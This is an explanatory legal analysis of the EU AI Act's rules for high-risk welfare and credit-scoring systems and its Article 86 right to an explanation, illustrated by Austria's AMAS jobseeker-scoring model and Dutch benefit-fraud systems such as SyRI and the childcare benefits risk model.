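Only an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, on the Commission's help site for the law, states that not all automated decision-making software is an AI system. A tool trained on thousands of past claims very probably is one, but a plain regression is harder to classify, as the Austrian jobseeker model shows. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

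The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* gives two routes to high-risk status. The first covers products, including many medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas. Point 5(a) of that list covers systems intended for public authorities, or others acting for them, to use in evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or in granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them.

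The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count housing benefit, but not tax remission, among these benefits. Classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, so the firm has to classify the tool before selling it. The city cannot avoid the rules by paying a contractor to run the tool.

A caseworker's involvement doesn't change the classification either. Real human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The draft guidelines classify even a tool that only flags claims for a human to investigate as high-risk, because the flag determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. This is clearer than the position under the GDPR.

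### The exemption, and why profiling defeats it

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
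- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The Commission reads these narrowly, and gives examples from benefit offices:

| Tool for a caseworker | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Translates applications | Exempt | Translation is a necessary step but does not decide eligibility |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It gives existing facts without evaluating them |
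| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The caseworker must review the relevant information before deciding |
| Answers legal questions about this applicant's eligibility | High-risk | Its answers materially influence the decision |
| Flags applications for possible fraud | High-risk | The flag affects access to the benefit |

The exemption is doubtful for the medical summaries. A summary that omits a diagnosis can lead to a refusal, and the exemption depends on the caseworker going back to the reports, which the tool is meant to save them from doing. According to the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk rules just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

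The housing tool cannot use the exemption, because it makes a recommendation about a particular case, which the Commission does not accept as a preparatory task. It would not qualify anyway, because it profiles people. An Annex III system that does so is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling has the same meaning here as in the GDPR, and clearly includes estimating whether an applicant has understated his income.

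The profiling rule matters more for tools with a smaller role. A tool that adds to each file a prediction of whether the applicant's income will rise within a year, but makes no recommendation, is still high-risk because it predicts a person's economic situation. This holds even if the firm calls the prediction background information, which the Commission accepts as preparatory in some cases. Sorting people by age or sex, however, is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it.

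The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, show that document to the authorities on request and enter the system in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept this registration but shortened the form. The database will still show which condition the provider relies on, but will no longer include a summary of its reasons. An applicant who suspects that a firm has misclassified a tool therefore has little information with which to check.

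The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Like the data protection authorities' guidelines, the Commission's guidelines will not bind courts.

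### What the firm must give the welfare office

Article 13 requires the firm to make the tool transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers* reproduces the wording, under which instructions for use must also be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". At a minimum, they cover:

- the provider's identity and contact details
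- the tool's purpose, its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known circumstances that could impair them or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, the tool's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and what the deployer needs in order to interpret that output
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups, and what input data it needs or what data the firm trained and tested it on
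- changes to the tool that the provider has planned in advance
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output
- the computing resources it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs

Article 13 requires the firm to inform the welfare office about the tool, but it gives the applicant no right to ask the firm how the tool works or why it recommended refusing him.

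aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* points engineers to explanation techniques as a way to supply the items on interpreting output. But the Act asks for a description of the tool's explanatory abilities only "where applicable", so it does not plainly require the tool to explain individual results. The office will later have to explain its decision to the applicant, and may find that it bought a tool that gives only a score. A sensible buyer would ask for reasons for each result in the contract.

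Article 14, on human oversight, requires the firm to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the tool. The design must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These measures allow caseworkers to disagree with the tool but cannot ensure that they will do so.

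### What the welfare office must do

Article 26 sets out most of the office's duties. The office must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the tool works. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs could be very important to an applicant who disputes the tool's recommendation.

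The office must also tell applicants, without being asked, that it uses the tool. Article 26(11), as quoted by the compliance software vendor Bluenote Logic, covers systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people, so the office owes this notice even though a caseworker decides. Recital 93 adds that the notice should state the tool's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and mention the right to an explanation. Without this notice, most applicants would not know there was a tool to ask about.

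Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the office first uses the tool. This duty falls on public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The office must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the tool
- which people and groups the tool is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
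- how staff will oversee it
- what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Under the 2026 amendment, the office can save paperwork by referring to its data protection impact assessment under the GDPR or copying parts of it, though such an assessment will not always cover matters such as a family losing its home.

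Article 49 also requires public registration. The firm enters the tool in the EU database with a short description of the data it uses and its operating logic, and uploads the instructions for use. The office then registers its use of the tool and adds a summary of its impact assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires public authorities to comply with this registration duty and bars them from using a high-risk system that its provider has not registered in the database.

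The applicant may be able to read the tool's instructions because they are in a public database. He could learn from them how accurate the tool is in general, or that it performs worse for the self-employed, but not how it assessed his bank statements. Systems for policing, migration and border control are listed in a non-public section of the database.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

*Article 86*, available from the AI Act Service Desk, sets out the applicant's own right to an explanation. Nearly every phrase in its first paragraph limits who can use that right or what they get.

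The right to an explanation belongs to "any affected person subject to a decision." This includes the applicant, because the office refused his claim, but not a researcher or journalist who wants to know how the tool works.

Article 86 requires that the decision be **"taken by the deployer."** The office clearly meets this condition because it both uses the tool and makes the decision. Credit scores are harder. If an agency runs the scoring system and a bank only buys the score, the agency is the deployer but the bank refuses the loan. Read literally, Article 86 then covers neither of them. A court could fill the gap as the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA, by treating the score itself as a decision.

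The right applies to decisions made **"on the basis of the output"**, without the word "solely", so it can cover a decision that a caseworker makes with the tool's help. How much the caseworker must rely on the tool is less clear. Recital 171 refers to a decision "mainly based" on the output, and an office could argue that a caseworker who did her own checks did not mainly rely on it. But lawmakers left "mainly" out of the article, and a recital cannot narrow a right whose wording is clear. The better reading is that the output must have made a real contribution to the decision.

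Article 86 applies to high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2 of the annex). It also does not cover systems that are high-risk only under Annex I, such as many medical devices, or systems validly exempted under Article 6(3). An applicant whom the office refused because of a bad AI summary of his medical reports would have no right under Article 86, if the Commission is right that such tools are exempt.

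Article 86 of the AI Act applies to a decision that produces "legal effects or similarly significantly affects that person." This resembles the test in Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 adds that the person must consider the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. Because this depends on the person's own view, applicants do not have to prove harm to get an explanation. Losing housing benefit would meet the test under either law.

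To explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", the office has to say what the tool did and how the caseworker used it. The GDPR does not clearly require this. If the office admits that the caseworker confirmed the recommendation without opening the file, the applicant has good evidence that the decision was in fact solely automated.

**"The main elements of the decision taken."** This seems to mean the facts and rules on which the office relied, whether they came from the tool or the caseworker. An adequate answer might read:

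> Our software estimated that your income was probably above the limit and recommended refusing your claim. The main reason was a series of payments into your account that you had not declared. A caseworker checked the payments, concluded that they were wages, and refused the claim because they put your income €240 a month above the limit.

If the payments were really a brother's loan repayments, the applicant now knows what to dispute. But the office could argue that it may leave out the second sentence, because the article mentions the role of the system and the elements of the decision, but not the reasons for the system's output. Recital 171 helps the applicant because it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising his rights, which is very close to the purpose the Court relied on in Dun and Bradstreet. When the caseworker has simply adopted the recommendation, the tool's reasons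 must surely be among the main elements of the decision, because it has no other basis.

Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions in EU law, or in national law that complies with it. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. If no caseworker had been involved, the applicant would have to use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR instead. Article 86 would therefore apply to fewer decisions if the Court of Justice extended the GDPR right to partly automated ones.

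The fallback clause should not leave the applicant without a claim to an explanation. If the office says that a caseworker made the decision, that supports his claim under Article 86, and if it says that the software did, he has a claim under the GDPR. The office would contradict itself if it gave one answer to refuse the GDPR claim and the other to refuse the Article 86 claim.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
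|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with effects that the person considers harmful |
| Human involvement | Real involvement has usually ended the right in national courts | Does not end the right |
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that made the decision |
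| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Must the system use the person's data? | Yes | No |
| Exceptions | Trade secrets and other people's data, balanced case by case, and restrictions in law | Critical infrastructure, restrictions in law, and rights that other EU law already provides |
| Time to answer | One month, which the controller can extend by two | None stated |

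### How much the right adds

Consumer groups such as BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, pressed for individual rights during the negotiations because the Commission's 2021 proposal included none. The best argument that Article 86 adds much is that it covers decisions in which a human takes part. Welfare offices and employers rarely leave an important decision entirely to software, and under the GDPR the drivers who sued Uber and Ola got no explanation of decisions that were only partly automated. The Act also allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions against companies that breach it, which would help bank customers but not people who apply for public benefits.

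The argument that it adds little starts from the fallback clause:

1. Since Dun and Bradstreet, the GDPR already gives people an explanation of solely automated decisions.
2. Other EU laws now cover many of the rest. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives borrowers an explanation when a creditor's assessment involves automated processing, and the Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers decisions that software only supports.
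3. Public authorities usually have to give reasons under national law anyway.
4. So Article 86 is left with few decisions, and with little to tell people about those.

The second premise is strong for loans and app-based work, where Article 86 may rarely be needed. The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a refusal letter can satisfy national law by stating that an applicant's income is too high, without mentioning that software raised the suspicion or that the caseworker followed it. Article 86 therefore adds a modest protection for people seeking benefits, school places and ordinary jobs.

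### When the duties start

The amending regulation postponed most rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council explain in its recitals that technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities they needed. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), who finds the Act's requirements for high-risk systems too demanding, criticizes the change in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for delaying the rules without fixing anything.

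The delay does not cover Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives that date as the general rule for the Act, and none of the exceptions it lists mentions Article 86. The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which include the rules on classification, instructions, oversight and impact assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for everything that was not already in force and that lawmakers did not postpone. Article 49 is in Section 5 of Chapter III, so formally the registration duty has started too.

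However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. There are two ways to read this:

- **The right already works.** Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can read the list. Lawmakers left Chapter IX alone, and their reasons for the delay have little to do with telling an applicant why an office refused him.
- **The right is empty until December 2027.** Annex III itself lists systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2). Until that provision applies, no system has the status that Article 86 requires.

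The second reading seems somewhat better. Under the first, the right would cover every listed system now but stop covering some of them in 2027, when the Article 6(3) exemption starts to apply, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended this.

Article 111 creates a bigger obstacle for the applicant. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date, except that the bans on certain practices apply regardless. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole law, shows that "operator" includes the deployer. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every system now in use predates it, and its deployer does not yet have to answer a request under Article 86. The recitals suggest this later date because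 they refer to the date of the "relevant provisions", but an applicant could object that Article 111 refers to the date on which Chapter III applies, and that parts of this chapter already apply.

Article 86 is in force, but probably nobody can rely on it before December 2027. In November 2024, a court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice about the article in case C-806/24, a dispute between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer over automatically calculated charges. The case is poorly suited to settling what Article 86 means, because the dispute arose before the article applied and Annex III does not list phone billing.

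### Systems already in use

Article 111 will still matter after 2027:

| System | When its operators must comply |
|---|---|
| New from 2 December 2027 | At once |
| Older, for private use, with no significant design change | Never, apart from the banned practices |
| Older, for private use, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Older, for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or from an earlier significant design change |

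If the firm launched the city's tool before December 2027, the tool falls in the last row, and an applicant may have to wait until August 2030 for an explanation. A private bank's customer may never get one under Article 86 if the bank keeps an old scoring system and a loan officer makes the final decision, however much the officer relied on the score.

The recitals extend this grace period to later units of the same type and model, provided that the first unit was launched before the deadline and the design has not changed. This gives firms a reason to launch before the deadline and change little afterwards. But credit models need regular retraining, and the Act does not say clearly whether retraining on new data is a significant design change. The answer could determine whether the exemption for older systems lasts for decades or only a year or two.

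### Fines

Breaching a duty listed in Article 99(4) can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The list includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 and, indirectly, the provider's duties under Articles 13 and 14, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86 or the impact assessment in Article 27. A bank therefore risks a fine set by the Act itself if it fails to tell customers that it uses a scoring system, but not if it tells them and then refuses to explain its decision.

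A deployer that refuses to give an explanation could still face a penalty. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down effective penalties for any infringement of the Act, so national law can, and arguably must, set one for breaches of Article 86. The amending regulation also lets the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body, fine breaches of any provision, including those not on the list. But this power covers only certain systems, such as those built on a general-purpose model from the same company group, and only deployers within that group, so the AI Office could not fine the city.

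Each member state also decides whether and to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies. An applicant whom the welfare office ignores can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but in some countries that authority may only be able to order the office to answer him.

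## The Austrian jobseeker model: explaining a regression

In October 2018 a contractor for Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), published the equation behind a system for scoring unemployed people. The equation was simple enough to work through with a calculator. AMS planned to make the system, known as AMAS, compulsory for its advisers in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it before then. The case shows what a readable model can and cannot explain.

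### What the model predicted

AMAS estimated how likely each unemployed person was to find work. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, describe one of its aims as helping caseworkers judge accurately how much help people needed in as little time as possible. The model's published documentation, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), defines success in two ways. The short-term test is at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment within seven months, and the long-term test is at least 180 days of employment within two years. The results put people into three groups, for which PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the planned support:

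| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | More than 66% chance of passing the short-term test | Quick placement in a job |
| Middle | Everyone else | Intensive support from the full range of services |
| Low | Less than 25% chance of passing the long-term test | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

The middle group was to get the most help, so a higher score did not always mean better treatment. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria: How Austerity Politics Are Made Effective*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) connect the system with cuts in public spending.

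The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weights for facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. A computer calculates the weights that best fit what happened to people in the past.

### One jobseeker's estimate

Suppose a 35-year-old Austrian woman has just lost her job. She completed an apprenticeship, works in a production occupation and looks after a child. She has been in work for most of the past four years, apart from one short period of unemployment. Her district is of type 3, on a scale of five types that AMS based on how many people lose and find jobs there. The published weights give her this total:

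| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Caring duties | −0.15 |
| District of type 3 | −0.18 |
| Production occupation | +0.17 |
| Registered unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| **Total** | **0.60** |

Her other characteristics, such as Austrian citizenship and good health, add nothing because they are already included in the starting value. Her estimated chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.60)), or 64.6%, so she just misses the high group. Whether she belongs in the middle or the low group depends on the long-term model, whose weights the documentation does not give. But only 5% of women with complete records fell into the low group when they first registered, so she is very probably in the middle group.

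Several single changes in her data would put her in the high group, while others would lower her score:

| Change | New estimate | Could she make this change? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with the same life | 70.9% | No |
| Aged under 30 | 67.5% | No |
| No caring duties | 67.9% | Hardly, while her child is young |
| Citizen of another EU country | 68.1% | In theory |
| District of type 1 | 68.6% | Yes, by moving house |
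| Unemployed in two of the past four years instead of one | 75.8% | No |
| A university entrance qualification or a degree | 58.2% | Yes, but it lowers her score |
| A past AMS training course | 59.6% | Yes, but it lowers her score |

The weight for being a woman explains only part of the rise in the first row, up to 67.7%. The rest comes from caring duties, which the documentation counts only for women, so they don't lower the result for a father with the same child. The number of possible combinations confirms this: the listed categories multiply to 108,000, but the documentation reports 81,000, which is the correct total only if caring duties make no difference for men.

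### When the reasons are traits nobody can change

The bank customer in the earlier example could learn from her explanation that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan, and she could try to pay on time in future. This jobseeker's explanation gives her little to act on. She can't become younger, and the only change within her power that would raise her score is moving to another district. Even that might not help her find work, because the model shows only that people in type 1 districts found jobs more often, not that moving there would have helped anyone else.

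The last two rows of the table show why reading the weights as advice would be a mistake. The weight for AMS courses is probably negative because AMS sends people on courses when they are already struggling, not because the courses harm their prospects. Similarly, people with several recent periods of unemployment may include many seasonal workers who reliably return to their jobs. A model that predicts who finds work does not estimate which programme would help a given person, which is what she would need to know to decide what to do.

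The explanation still helps her check facts. If AMS has recorded her district wrongly, she can get it corrected. Reasons she can't act on are also often the ones most worth contesting. She learns from the equation that the system counts a child against mothers but not against fathers, which she couldn't learn from a refusal letter about "labour market prospects". She could take this to a lawyer or an equality body.

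It is less clear whether this harms the jobseeker, because being a woman keeps her out of the high group and so probably gets her more support. But if the long-term model has similar weights, an older woman with health problems could fall below 25% for the same reason and lose access to the costly training. AMS could answer that the weights only reflect how employers treat women and that ignoring this would make the predictions worse. That is a reasonable defence of using the score to give people more help, but a poor one of using it to give them less.

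### What the equation does not explain

AMS said it chose these variables because labour-market programmes already used them to define their target groups and because it wanted the model to sort people as accurately as possible. It added that employment history had the strongest influence. These reasons explain the choice of variables in general terms, but not why education has only three levels, so that a school-leaving certificate counts the same as a doctorate. The documentation says that accuracy was considered in choosing the cutoffs, but gives no reason for preferring 66% to, say, 60%, a choice that decides which group the woman in the example is put in.

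An equation also does not show how often its predictions are wrong. Holl and colleagues publish some figures on how often the predictions were correct, measured as the share of people in the group for whom the prediction came true.

| People | In the low group | Correct | In the high group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records, at the start | 4% | 85% | 32% | 80% |
| Men, complete records, at the start | 3% | 85% | 39% | 80% |
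| Women, complete records, at the start | 5% | 84% | 21% | 80% |
| Migration background, after six months | 31% | 83% | – | – |
| Fragmented records, Vienna, at the start | 29% | 89% | 0% | 80% |

The first row covers about 440,000 cases. If 32% of them were in the high group and a fifth of those predictions were wrong, the model would have marked about 28,000 people as likely to find work quickly when they did not.

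The model was about equally accurate for men and women, but it put nearly twice the share of men in the high group. A reader could not infer a gap that large from the small weight for sex. Part of the gap must come from other facts that differ between men and women, such as occupation and work history. The figures also leave out the opposite error, people who would have found work quickly but were not in the high group. They are not broken down by age or disability, although the largest personal weights are for being over 50 (−0.70) and for a health impairment (−0.67).

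The biggest omission is that the published equation covers only the short-term test, at the start of unemployment, for people with four years of complete insurance records. AMS used separate versions for young people, recent migrants and others with gaps in their records, and recalculated the chances every three months for the first two years. Among people with complete records who had been unemployed for two years, 65% were in the low group. So the people most likely to lose access to expensive training were mostly people who could not check their result with the published equation.

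Campaigners at epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, asked for the source code in June 2019. The reply from AMS (2019) began by naming the open-source programs its contractor used, including the database PostgreSQL. The economic research institute WIFO (2022) was able to rebuild the profiling, but it used records from 2014 to 2017 that an ordinary jobseeker does not have. AMS prepared a text for answering jobseekers' questions, which listed the kinds of data it used and explained that work history meant the past four years, including courses and subsidised jobs. Such a list would not meet the standard of the Dun and Bradstreet ruling, because it does not explain how AMS used the data to reach a jobseeker's result.

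Finally, no equation can show what an adviser does with the score. The model only "suggests" a group, according to a ministry leaflet, BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), and the courts spent five years considering whether that was true.

### Five years in court

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the processing from 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It gave two main reasons, according to the ruling of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). First, the statute governing AMS did not expressly allow it to create new information about people by profiling them. Second, internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers but did not bind AMS externally, so some decisions might rest on the score alone.

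The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It found that the statute let AMS use the data to assess people's prospects, with or without a computer, and that Article 22 did not apply because advisers made the final decision. The authority had objected that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the scores routinely. The court answered that this concerned how well AMS supervised its staff, not whether the system was lawful. That distinction is hard to accept, because if routine adoption is a predictable result of how an agency organises its work, it is part of how the system operates.

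The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it, on 21 December 2023. It agreed that the statute described AMS's tasks clearly enough to justify using the data, including health data. On Article 22 it disagreed with the lower court:

1. By the SCHUFA test, the AMAS score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines which group a jobseeker joins, and that has legal or similarly significant effects on her.
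2. Guidelines and training may show that advisers do not follow the score blindly, but a score can be decisive even when nobody follows it blindly.
3. The lower court had not established how advisers used the score or what weight they gave to other facts, so it had to hear the case again.

The ruling also matters for other public bodies because it applies SCHUFA inside a single organisation. AMS had both the model and the advisers, so the gap in protection that worried the Court of Justice did not exist. The Austrian judges relied instead on the broader point that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by formally separating a score from the decision it influences. They found nothing in the AMS statute that would authorise such a system under Article 22(2), but left open whether another legal basis existed.

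AMS won again at the second hearing. PPC Land reports that on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first and were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when their assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check it if they had doubts, and AMS monitored whether they changed scores. Training drew their attention to factors the model did not include, such as debts, housing and motivation.

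The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though an extraordinary one remained possible, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Although AMS won, it had already deleted the system and its data in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving it (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*).

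### Do caseworkers overrule the score?

The safeguards that persuaded the court are better than Uber's, which the Amsterdam judges rejected for lack of evidence. But most of AMS's safeguards concern what it allowed and told its advisers to do. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation. The court replied that nothing indicated AMS's advisers would do so, but it was predicting how they would use a system that never became compulsory.

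Evidence from other countries is mixed on whether caseworkers follow a computer's output. Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, also with a caseworker nominally in charge. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that caseworkers changed the computer's result in fewer than one case in a hundred. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a randomised trial in Switzerland in which half the caseworkers in several offices received a computer's suggestion of the best programme for each client. These caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the suggestions.

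It is hard to believe that the Polish caseworkers really agreed with the computer so often, at least if their system made mistakes as often as AMAS, which was wrong about one person in five in its high group. Nobody could foresee all those mistakes in an interview, but an attentive adviser should catch more than one in a hundred. The Swiss result shows that human review can also be genuine. Since either outcome is possible, a court should ask for the correction rate before it decides, and an agency that wants to rely on human review should record that rate from the first day of a pilot.

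If the score is decisive, the jobseeker is also entitled under Article 15(1)(h) to an explanation of her result. If it isn't, Austrian courts give her no such right, and publishing the equation is voluntary. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill that gap for a future system, but only if the system counts as AI.

### Is a regression an AI system?

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The system may or may not adapt after deployment. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It lists learning from data as one way to infer, and describes inference as going beyond basic data processing.

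AMAS appears to be an AI system under this wording. People chose its variables and cutoffs, but a computer used past cases to estimate the 0.14 deduction for being a woman. A points table with the same weights would fall outside the definition if officials had set those weights themselves.

The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system suggest the opposite. The Commission accepts that linear and logistic regression can infer, but mentions both as well-established methods that do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats long use of a method as a sign that the method belongs in this category. Read broadly, the passage excludes AMAS and nearly every traditional econometric model from the definition.

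There are good reasons to read it narrowly. It appears in a discussion of systems that speed up or approximate mathematical optimisation, and the examples given, such as physics simulations and the allocation of satellite bandwidth, have little in common with scoring the unemployed. Annex III also lists credit scoring, where logistic regression has been a standard method for decades. Lawmakers can hardly have meant to regulate credit scoring but exclude the usual way of doing it. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice could well prefer the narrow reading.

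A broad exclusion would reward agencies for choosing models people can read, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems address more than complexity. They require instructions describing performance for particular groups, notice to the people affected and an account of the system's role in the decision, all of which would have given Austrian jobseekers information that was not in the equation.

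For economists in government, what a regression is used for matters more than the method. A ministry that estimates the average effect of a training scheme decides nothing about any individual, so nobody has a right to an explanation of the estimate under Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act. If an office uses the same technique to rank claimants, the GDPR applies whether or not the model is AI, and the office would be unwise to rely on the guidelines to avoid the AI Act. In a letter to public bodies, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) observed that they were increasingly turning to AI as budgets tightened. Kopf said that a successor to AMAS would probably use AI instead of regression. Such a system would be much easier to classify under the Act, but jobseekers might no longer be able to check any of it with a calculator.

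## Dutch welfare-fraud models: secrecy, complexity and an interpretable alternative

Austria published its equation for scoring jobseekers, so anyone with a calculator could check it. Dutch authorities have used or tested four systems for finding fraud and errors in benefit claims, and some were much easier for outsiders to understand than others. The state kept the SyRI model secret even from a court. Tax officials acted on risk scores without knowing the reasons for them. Rotterdam's model put 315 facts through 500 decision trees. Amsterdam designed its model so that people could read it. All four systems selected people for investigation, and officials then decided about their benefits.

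### SyRI: a model the judges could not see

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked records from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other public bodies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. If someone's combined records looked suspicious, the social affairs inspectorate could issue a "risk report" marking that person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

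Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state over SyRI and won on 5 February 2020. The Hague District Court published its judgment in English as *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The state had told the judges that SyRI gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and ignored anyone who scored below a cutoff. It called this a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the model, the indicators or the data used in any particular project, because people could then adapt their behaviour.

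That reason has some force. In an earlier project, officials compared water consumption with the records of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities to check where people really lived. Anyone who knew this could have left a tap running. The court did not require the state to publish everything, but it wanted other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It reasoned as follows:

1. Fighting benefit fraud is a good enough reason to interfere with private life, but the interference must be proportionate.
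2. SyRI could use very large amounts of data, and the state had applied it only in "problem" neighbourhoods. It might therefore pick people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background.
3. Nobody outside could check whether the state had this risk under control, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began.
4. So the law did not strike a fair balance and breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

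The claimants had concentrated on Article 8, which suited their case because it let the judges review the whole law without examining what SyRI had done to any one person. The secrecy would have made that examination almost impossible. The court interpreted Article 8 in light of the GDPR's principles, especially transparency.

The judges held that a risk report significantly affects a person even if no investigation follows. They did not decide whether the report was a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the answer would not have changed the result. The state had argued that it met the exceptions to Article 22 anyway. That argument would be hard to maintain after the SCHUFA ruling, under which a law that authorises automated decisions must let people challenge them, because people cannot challenge a report they don't know exists.

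The court also refused to order the state to disclose its risk models, partly because the claimants could ask for them in administrative proceedings. The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis without establishing whether the model discriminated.

### The childcare benefits scandal: scores without reasons

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and later reclaims any excess. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, describes the model. A self-learning algorithm scored every application on dozens of indicators, such as the number of children. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Each month, staff checked the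 100 applications with the highest scores.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff did not learn why an application had scored highly. When an application was selected, the family's payments stopped immediately. Parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, over one missing signature. It automatically treated many parents who owed more than €3,000 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so they could not repay in instalments.

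Secrecy may have been the main obstacle to understanding the model. Amnesty calls it a black box, but also describes a system that gave points for each risk factor and added them up. If that description is right, both the official and the parent could have seen from a printed list of the points why the application stood out.

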